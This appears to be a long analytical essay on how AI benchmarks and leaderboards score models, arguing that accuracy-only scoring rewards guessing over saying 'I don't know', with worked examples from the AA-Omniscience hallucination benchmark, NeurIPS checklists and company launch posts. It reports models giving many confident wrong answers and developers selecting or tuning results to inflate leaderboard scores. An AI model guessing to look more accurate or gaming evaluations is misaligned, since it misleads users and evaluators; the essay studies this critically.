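Since 2008, machine translation researchers have held a yearly contest in which organisers check how closely the metrics submitted by developers agree with human judgements of the same translations. Statistics has no such contest, because nobody can rank p-values and confidence intervals by how well they match the truth. If evidence alone could displace an entrenched metric, we would expect it to have done so in machine translation.

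For a long time, machine translation researchers did not replace BLEU. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 99% of them used BLEU, and about three quarters used no other automatic metric. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better.

The coordination problem explains much of this. To show an improvement over earlier systems, an author needs a score to compare with theirs, and the earlier papers report BLEU scores. Marie and colleagues found that authors increasingly copied these scores for comparison, often without checking that the test data and the BLEU calculation were the same. An author who wanted to switch also couldn't know which of the many rival metrics others would choose.

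The contest's 2022 report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task: Stop Using BLEU*, recommended metrics based on neural networks instead. The best known of these, COMET, uses a language model trained on people's ratings of translations, so it can recognise that "delayed" and "postponed" mean much the same thing.

Many papers since then have reported COMET, often alongside BLEU. Similarly, authors in medicine added confidence intervals but kept their p-values. The count by Marie and colleagues ends in 2020, so it can't show how many authors have dropped BLEU altogether.

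The replacement metric, COMET, has faults too. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET scores to choose among possible translations. Some of the chosen translations contained wrong numbers or names because COMET wasn't sensitive enough to such errors. These mistakes are easy to miss when a metric is used only to rank finished systems, and they matter more once developers start to optimise for the metric.

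### New questions, same scoring

GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks for AI models, appeared in 2018, and within about a year the best models had passed its estimate of human performance. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019. MMLU followed in 2020 with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and in 2024 MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Although some of GLUE's tasks used other measures, the scoring hardly changed, and each new benchmark mostly used the share of right answers.

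The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers adjusted its scores for guessing but did not solve the problem. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, launched the leaderboard in 2023, replaced its six tests with harder ones in 2024 and stopped updating it in 2025. In 2024 the maintainers also rescaled the scores so that random guessing would earn zero. The change resembles the old SAT rule but gives a model no reason to abstain.

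On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that can answer 40 and guesses at random on the other 60 will get about 15 of the guesses right. Rescaled accuracy is raw accuracy minus the 25% expected from chance, divided by the remaining 75%. The exam rule for four options deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer.

| | Guesses on 60 questions | Abstains on 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
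| Accuracy | 55% | 40% |
| Rescaled accuracy | 40% | 20% |
| Score with the exam deduction | 40 | 40 |

Rescaling accurately scores the model that guesses when it can't answer, but it halves the score of an equally capable model that abstains. The deduction for wrong answers gives both models the same score. To favour the model that abstains, the maintainers would have needed a larger penalty.

A set of questions is clearly too easy once the best models all score close to the maximum and nobody can rank them. Developers who want to show that their newest model is better then need a harder test as much as anyone does. Accuracy doesn't fail in this visible way, because with hard enough questions it will always produce a ranking, however many wrong answers the models give when they could have said "I don't know".

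## Could AI conferences, journals and funders change how models are scored?

The designers of a new AI benchmark can choose any scoring rule, but most also want to publish a paper describing the benchmark. Conferences and journals can reject that paper, and funders can refuse to fund the benchmark. The best-known machine learning conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), has used its power to ask for documentation and error bars, but none of the 16 questions on its 2026 checklist is about abstention.

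### What can they refuse?

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers as journals do in other fields. In 2026 NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks a completed checklist. Its call for benchmark papers also requires data and code that reviewers can open without asking the authors, a machine-readable description of any new dataset in a format called Croissant, and working code for any benchmark suite. According to the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers, the organisers checked the Croissant files and rejected papers that clearly failed.

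Rules that require judgement are harder to enforce. In 2014 NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, who disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). Even the 2026 rules are inconsistent about code. The call requires it for a benchmark suite, but the reviewers' guidelines only "strongly encourage" it for benchmark papers.

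A funder can act earlier than a conference, before anyone has written a benchmark's questions or fixed its scoring. But someone has to check that grantees meet the funder's conditions, and the National Institutes of Health failed to make sure that its own trials reported their results. Grant conditions also don't bind a company that pays for its own benchmarks, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA.

### How the error-bar question grew

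NeurIPS began its reproducibility programme in 2019 with a policy on sharing code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. The organisers expected code with accepted papers but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

Authors were less willing to report uncertainty. Pineau and colleagues found that 87% said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but 36% called error bars "not applicable". Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so at least a quarter were probably experimental papers whose authors saw no need for error bars.

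In 2021 the organisers introduced a broader paper checklist, and its statistical question has since grown, as the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) describes in *standard error of what now*. At first it was one line about error bars, for instance across repeated runs with different random seeds. The 2023 version also mentioned statistical significance, and in 2024 the organisers added a long paragraph of instructions. Authors now have to explain what variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

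Authors can still answer "No" when NeurIPS asks whether they report error bars. NeurIPS gives "too computationally expensive" as an example of an acceptable reason for leaving them out, and tells reviewers that a "No" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Other conferences are mostly no stricter. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, doesn't reject submissions that lack its checklist, but it requires one for accepted papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) records checklists at AAAI and IJCAI from 2021 and at ICML from 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has invited a statement but not required one. The ACL conferences on language processing introduced a checklist in 2020 that authors had to complete, but it did not require them to include anything in the paper.

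### Do the answers match the papers?

About 40% of authors at NeurIPS 2019 said they had provided code with their first submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the other 28.5% may have included a link that reviewers overlooked, but code is one of the easiest items to check.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four ACL conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" throughout without checking, because they could not submit a paper with a blank form.

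*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because an author who invented the results can complete it just as easily as an honest one.

Automated checking helps only if the program examines more than the author's description. In 2024 NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, report that authors submitted 234 papers to it. Of the 78 who answered a later survey, over 70% found it useful. The researchers also showed that an author could get a more lenient assessment by using AI to rewrite the justifications for those answers.

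*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more recent system that tries to check the results themselves. Submitting authors list each experimental figure and table in their paper's main text. An AI agent follows their instructions for reproducing the results, within a budget set by the conference, and asks them to explain or fix any problems. This could catch an invented error bar, but only if the agent has the code and enough computing power to repeat the experiment.

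### Did authors report uncertainty more often?

Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Authors documented their work much better by the end of that period. For example, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. But most of the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists.

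The researchers tracked seven kinds of documentation at each conference, giving 35 trends. If checklists had sped up improvement, most trends should have become steeper after the checklists were introduced. Only 15 did, fewer than expected by chance.

This test treats a compulsory checklist and an optional statement as the same reform. At NeurIPS alone, five of the seven trends were steeper afterwards. The share of papers there that reported hardware had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, and then rose by 11.7 points a year. An author can name the computer in one sentence, so this change resembles psychologists' printing of confidence intervals they didn't use. Across the five conferences combined, use of open datasets rose more slowly after 2018, but it had little room left to grow, since 91% of papers used them by 2024.

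Error bars were not among the seven items. The ACL study found signs that authors reported summary statistics, such as averages and error bars, more often after the checklist. However, it compared authors' own checklist answers with researchers' manual checks of papers from before 2020, so if authors overstate what they report, some of the apparent rise is not real.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that none of the four ICLR 2017 papers with results on SQuAD, a reading test, used statistical tests or confidence intervals. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that about 46% of eligible papers from 2024 to 2026 reported uncertainty when they compared systems using an AI judge. A language model did the counting for the 2026 paper, and it agreed with human checkers about 88% of the time. The two counts cover different kinds of papers, so they can't show how much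 reporting rose or whether checklists caused the rise.

### An error bar for 80%

Evan Miller proposed a statistical approach to testing language models in *Adding error bars to evals* (2024), which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) cites. The basic calculation is short. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. If the questions are a random sample of similar questions and independent of one another, the standard error is

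√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Clustered questions widen the interval. A reading test may have 100 passages with five questions on each, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. If results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The interval then runs from about 74% to 86%.

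**Paired comparisons** usually make the interval for a difference narrower. Suppose a second model gets 390 of the same 500 questions right, or 78%. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the interval for the 2-point difference runs from −3 to +7 points, so either model could be better. But suppose those 390 questions are all among the 400 that the first model got right. The models then differ on only ten questions, and the standard error of the difference is

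√((0.02 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 0.006.

The interval now runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the first model is clearly ahead on accuracy.

Small tests need a different formula. For 12 right answers out of 15, the usual calculation gives an interval from 60% to just over 100%, although no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 55% to 93%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper whose title advises against the usual method with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints".

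Recht doubts that such calculations help anyone. He argues that researchers can simply read the answers when there are only 15 questions, and that a machine that solves even one very hard problem is already interesting. This is a good argument if the claim is that a model *can* solve such a problem, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether a model with 12 right answers is better than one with 10. Recht also complains that nobody has shown that the statistical rules improve papers, and the studies of checklists provide little evidence to the contrary.

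### Better error bars, same reward for guessing

Suppose the two models in the paired comparison have learned the same facts. The second answers "I don't know" to 90 questions, while the first guesses on those 90 and gets 10 right.

| | Guesses when unsure | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 390 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 76.5% to 83.5% | 74.4% to 81.6% |
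| Score per 100 questions with L = 1 | 60 | 74 |

The paired comparison correctly shows that the guessing model's lead in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. This strengthens the impression that it is the better model, even though it gives five times as many wrong answers as the other.

A conference could get error bars on every result it publishes and still leave models with the same incentive to guess rather than express uncertainty about an answer by abstaining. Error bars measure only the evaluator's uncertainty about the score.

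Researchers also seem to neglect uncertainty in a model's predictions more than uncertainty in their own results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023. More than half gave no estimate of uncertainty in their results, and only about 3% of the image classification papers reported the usual measure of calibration error.

Error bars would matter more if evaluators penalised wrong answers. For a model that answers every question, a penalty of L per wrong answer makes the interval 1 + L times as wide. The guesser's accuracy of 80% has a margin of 3.5 points, but its score with L = 9 has a margin of 35 points. A benchmark with a heavy penalty therefore needs many more questions to separate models that rarely abstain.

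### What the reviews of benchmarks found

The largest recent review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), examines construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability its designers claim it does. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and reviewed 445 that introduced or studied benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* also describes a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming.

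Some tests fail in more basic ways. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) checked samples from tests used for Icelandic, several of which had been machine-translated or generated with a language model. It found no valid examples in the sample from an Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

Designers can also bias a benchmark by how they choose its questions. Wohnig and colleagues object that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against a new model of equal ability. For example, suppose two models each solve half of all possible tasks. On a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first would score 100% and the second 0%.

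Reviewers could also treat the reward for guessing as a problem of construct validity. If a benchmark's authors say it measures knowledge, but a model can gain several points by guessing more often, its accuracy score partly measures something else. The 2026 NeurIPS rules give reviewers a reason to raise this. The conference renamed its benchmark track "Evaluations & Datasets" and now expects authors to explain what claims their data can support and under what assumptions.

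However, expert reviews are slow. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that specialists applied an earlier checklist for agent benchmarks by hand, and proposes an automated audit that works the same way across many tests.

### What would a rule for abstentions look like?

A conference could require every paper that introduces a benchmark to report how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined to answer. Readers could use these counts to calculate a model's score under any penalty for wrong answers. An organiser could check for the counts as quickly as a medical editor checks for a trial registration, especially if authors had to enter them in a machine-readable file like the one NeurIPS already requires for datasets.

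The rule would need to cover a few details:

- **Instructions to the model.** Moon's small models abstained far more often after a single added line offered the option, so authors would have to publish the exact wording and say whether it mentioned a penalty. Ravikumar warns that requiring a special "abstain" response could favour companies that can retrain their models to give it, unless the benchmark itself supplies instructions that work for everyone.
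- **Safety refusals.** A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may know the answer perfectly well. Ravikumar would count such refusals separately from admissions of ignorance.
- **Different groups of users.** If a model knows little about medicine in Swahili, it should abstain more often in Swahili. But the overall count would hide how many fewer answers those users get, so Ravikumar recommends reporting abstentions by language and other groups, along with accuracy on the questions attempted.
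- **Exceptions.** Long essays don't divide neatly into right, wrong and abstained. Authors would need a way to opt out, but they should have to justify it, given how many at NeurIPS 2019 called error bars "not applicable".

Requiring the counts would take little effort and is the part of the reform most likely to succeed. It would not be enough to change the headline metric, since authors could print all three counts in a table and still announce the accuracy. A stronger rule would require benchmark developers to score an abstention above a wrong answer in new benchmarks, or justify scoring the two alike. Reviewers would then have to judge those justifications, and their judgments would be inconsistent.

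Ravikumar suggests that benchmark maintainers first publish the new scores beside accuracy, then show that these scores change the rankings in ways that matter, and only then make them the main result. The history of confidence intervals suggests that many maintainers would stop after the first step. Ravikumar concedes that HELM, which has reported calibration alongside accuracy, has not changed what the leading rankings reward.

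Researchers can begin the second step without a new rule. In 2026 NeurIPS invited papers that compare ways of evaluating models and show how different assumptions lead to different conclusions. Someone who rescored ten popular benchmarks with several penalties could submit the results there without building a model or outperforming an existing one.

### Scores that never go through peer review

Conferences cannot reject the scores that the leading companies announce on their own websites. But company researchers follow academic norms when they submit papers. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with and without industry authors on each kind of documentation. Papers with industry authors did better in 200 comparisons and worse in 177, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the share of papers with industry authors has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021.

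A conference therefore influences these companies mainly through the benchmarks they choose to run, and many of those don't come from conferences either. Of the four older benchmarks that Ravikumar checked, MMLU and HellaSwag appeared at conferences, while OpenAI released HumanEval (a programming test) and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) as preprints. A rule for new papers would affect none of them unless their maintainers chose to follow it.

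Even when a benchmark comes from a conference, a company can run it and publish only the accuracy. The designers can make that less likely by having their official scoring program print the penalised score first, with the three counts beneath it. A company could still easily calculate accuracy from the counts, but competitors and journalists could point out that it had not used the benchmark's own headline metric.

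## Could leaderboards and AI companies change the headline scores?

A leaderboard operator that runs the tests itself doesn't need a company's permission to publish an unflattering score. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm whose rankings developers and business customers follow, tests new models and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Since January 2026, part of that score has depended on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

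### A test on which most models scored below zero

The firm launched its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. The models can't search the web. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but are not told of any penalty or confidence threshold.

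The error penalty is L = 1, and partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions. The firm divides the total by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, so scores run from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. GPT-5 (at high effort) tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of questions right, but it got about 49% wrong and scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong.

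A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues cite the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which had appeared only about ten weeks earlier. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis agrees that grading without penalties encourages developers to build models that attempt everything. But it limits the argument to facts, pointing out that in programming, an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

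### What the index pays for a guess

Two months later, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to the firm, accuracy on the benchmark counts for 10% of the index in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%.

The index does not use the benchmark's net score. It uses accuracy and the hallucination rate, which the firm defines as

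wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

Readers can easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 15, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 30 questions it didn't get right. But only 15 of its 85 answers were wrong.

The weights determine when guessing raises a model's score. Suppose a model is unsure about a share u of the questions and answers the rest correctly. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its hallucination rate is 0. Now suppose it guesses on one question out of N, with probability p of being right.

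1. On average, accuracy rises by p/N, which adds 10p/N points to the index.
2. With probability 1 − p, the guess is wrong. It is then one error among the uN questions that the model did not get right, so the hallucination rate rises by 1/(uN). The average cost is 5(1 − p)/(uN) points.
3. The guess pays if 10p > 5(1 − p)/u, and so if p > 1/(1 + 2u).

The penalty therefore depends on how much the model knows. The last column converts each threshold into the equivalent error penalty, L = 1/(2u).

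| Share of questions on which the model is unsure | A first guess pays above | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 71% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 83% | 5 |

A strong model has more reason to abstain than a weak one, although a false answer from either can do the same harm. Making the test harder also increases u, which weakens the penalty even if the weights stay the same. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy and cut the test to 3,000 questions (version 1.1).

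Further guesses help a model less than the first, because each right answer shrinks the set of questions the firm uses to calculate the hallucination rate. For example, a model might be unsure on 50 of 100 questions and would be right 60% of the time if it guessed.

| Guesses | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Points towards the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 62 | 8 | 21% | 10.1 |
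| 50 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 8.0 |

The model gains slightly from a few guesses but loses 2 points by guessing every time. But making all 50 guesses would raise its net score on the benchmark from 50 to 60. So guessing every time can lower one of the two measures that the firm publishes from the same answers and raise the other.

The index formula can even lower a model's score when it learns a correct answer. A model with 80 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 abstentions scores 10 points. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 63%, and its score falls to 9.94. This happens whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions that the model doesn't get right. A fixed penalty for each error would avoid this problem.

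### The weights since January

| Index version | Accuracy | Avoiding hallucinations | A first guess pays above (u = 0.5) | A first guess pays above (u = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 67% | 83% |
| 4.1, June 2026 | 8% | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1, September to November 2026 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 71% |

VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the two measures had equal weight in version 4.0. In June the firm made accuracy count twice as much, which made guessing more attractive. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained the new weights as a general move towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, but gave no reason for changing the balance between these two measures. In September the firm raised both weights but kept the new ratio.

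Most of the rest of the index measures whether models complete tasks, though one 5% component scores a task as zero if the model breaks a guardrail. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models are told to state their confidence in each answer, but the index counts only the right answers. The firm could therefore calculate a Brier score for every model it has tested on these questions without rerunning them.

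### The leading models in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis reported these hallucination rates on version 1.1 of the benchmark:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the others date from late October. Chance can't explain the large gaps. The rate for Opus 5.5 is based on roughly 1,000 questions that the model didn't get right, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

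A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. Readers can compare models more fully by using the net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A model's net score and either its accuracy or its hallucination rate are enough to calculate the other figures to within a small rounding error.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
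|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 48 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% | 69% |
| Points towards the index (maximum 15) | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Ranking these three models by accuracy exactly reverses their order by net score. Fable 5.1 has also roughly reached the point where learning the answer to a question it used to abstain on would no longer raise its index score.

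The 5% weight can change the overall ranking. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the whole index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. If the firm had given all 15% to accuracy, Carbon would have lost about 2.3 points relative to Opus 5.5 and fallen behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain 2.4 points if it matched Carbon's hallucination rate and kept its own accuracy.

### Did companies respond to the index?

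Some models' hallucination rates fell sharply after the index began to count hallucinations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in January. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

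Other rates don't fit the idea that the index caused these improvements. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, with its rate of 92%, months after the index started to penalize such behaviour. Anthropic had some of the lowest rates when the benchmark launched, including 26% for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its Opus 5.5 was no better a year later, and Fable 5.1 was worse. The questions had changed by then, but Anthropic's rates show no sign of a fall like Google's.

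Companies also had other reasons to reduce hallucinations. Customers complain about invented facts, and OpenAI's researchers were arguing against accuracy-only scoring before AA-Omniscience existed. Every major developer faced the same index at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, just as there was none for the statisticians' statements. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as a record showing that a developer used this score to choose between two versions of a model.

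The rise in the reported rate from 51% in September to 59% in November also doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. The first figure is from the original 6,000 questions and the second from the revised 3,000, and the firm warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

### What companies choose to announce

Companies still write their own launch announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, opens with the share of tasks solved on three tests: 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test. These scores don't measure how often the model will make something up, which is what someone asking a factual question most needs to know.

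The post did include a hallucination rate, which changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% at first, 2% when most people could first open the post, and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI told her that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, though that is a large variation for a rate this low.

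OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% are for the same model. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI used an internal test, but readers can't tell how the tests differ. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, included barely any details, not even the number of questions. News reports repeated OpenAI's number anyway. The Next Web (2026), for instance, reported a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%.

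In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had sections on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but no section heading mentioned hallucination. Anthropic has reported a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1. So at least one large developer is willing to publish such a figure, though it did so in its system cards, which far fewer people read than launch posts.

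Companies also choose the conditions of a test. OpenAI says in its post that it reports the highest score from any effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with an especially powerful set of tools but 63% with the benchmark's standard set. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that it is normal for numbers to shift in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

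### Who pays for the leaderboards?

An independent operator also has commercial interests. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, from $3,000 a quarter, to the AI labs it ranks and to other businesses. It also offers "AI Launch Support", which includes performance metrics, brand assets and independent validation. The firm therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, but also to protect its reputation, because a ranking that nobody trusts is useless in a launch. The published weights contain no evidence that it has favoured a customer. Because the formula is public, outsiders can calculate who gains from each change to it.

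Arena, the leaderboard based on people's votes, shows how an operator's rules can help some companies more than others. It began as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and became a company in 2025, with $100 million from investors. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere and several universities, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, which a developer can use to train models that voters like.

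Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, in the same way that p-hacking inflates results. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will be rated about 20 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the 25-point range that covered the top models of four companies in March 2026.

Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that all developers could submit models for testing, so it was not unfair if some submitted more than others. New votes after a model's release would also remove the part of its advantage that came from luck. But a company that can afford to build and test dozens of versions would still have an advantage. Cohere also has an interest in the dispute, since its own models compete on the leaderboard.

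Llama 4 reached second place on Arena with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. Arena updated its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, as Forlini recalls.

AA-Omniscience is better protected against this kind of selection because the firm keeps about 90% of the questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. The firm had just replaced the public questions it released in 2025 with a new set, so this result can't rule out later cheating, but it does provide a baseline. If a model later scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones,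 its developer has probably trained on the public ones. By September, private test material made up 40% of the whole index, double the earlier share, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Faster than a journal, and easier to reverse

An index operator can apply a new rule to existing models by rescoring their answers or running the models again, whereas a journal editor can change only future papers and needs each author to cooperate. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. In version 4.0 it dropped three benchmarks that companies had long cited in their marketing, without having to persuade any of those companies. Changing the index avoids much of the coordination problem, because every model in the ranking switches at once.

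The same speed makes rankings unstable. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves a passage from 3 September, the day OpenAI released the model, in which Artificial Analysis found that Astra performed similarly on its index to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2 of the index, which put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol but still behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 9 September, after the firm had replaced more of the tests, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. The firm said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were improving too fast to wait any longer. There were good reasons to replace tests that had become too easy, but the changes made a company's position depend on the week in which a customer looked.

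Other people's comparisons can't always keep up with new versions of the index. Raschka, a researcher who maintains a gallery of 110 language models, had version 5.0 scores for only 15 of them on 2 November. He keeps the older scores beside the new ones and warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests rather than the models.

An operator also can't make anyone use its index. A company with a poor hallucination rate can still release its model and advertise its results on other tests. The index has influence only while customers and journalists ask about it. Artificial Analysis can also weaken the penalty at any time, as it did in June by changing two numbers in a list of ten.

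## Could standards bodies, regulators and buyers require different scores?

A benchmarking firm can change its scoring overnight because nobody else has to agree. Laws and contracts are harder to change, so a scoring rule written into one would last longer, whether it was good or bad. Official guidance on AI evaluation has grown quickly since 2025. Much of it deals with how uncertain a score is, and far less of it deals with the difference between a wrong answer and an "I don't know".

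### How voluntary advice gains force

A standards body can't fine a company or ban its products. Its documents gain force when somebody with that kind of power relies on them.

Legislators can refer to a standard in a law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The company may use another method, but then it must show that the method is good enough. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, ties developers to standards more loosely. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they take account of national and international standards.

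Private parties can rely on a standard too. Auditors need written criteria, buyers can copy a standard's requirements into a contract, and insurers can charge more to a company that ignores the standard. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting. An insurer that covers harm from false answers would have good reason to ask how many a model gives, and little reason to care about its accuracy as such.

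All of this eases the coordination problem, because every company that wants to sell in the same market faces the same demand.

### What the US standards agency recommends

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to running benchmarks. The guide is voluntary, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says good evaluation practices can help organisations decide what to buy.

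The NIST AI 800-2 draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. It does not cover asking a model how confident it is, an omission that Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Most AI agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily but their reliability improved only slightly. The researchers asked NIST to recommend collecting models' confidence, which evaluators could then judge with calibration measures and proper scoring rules.

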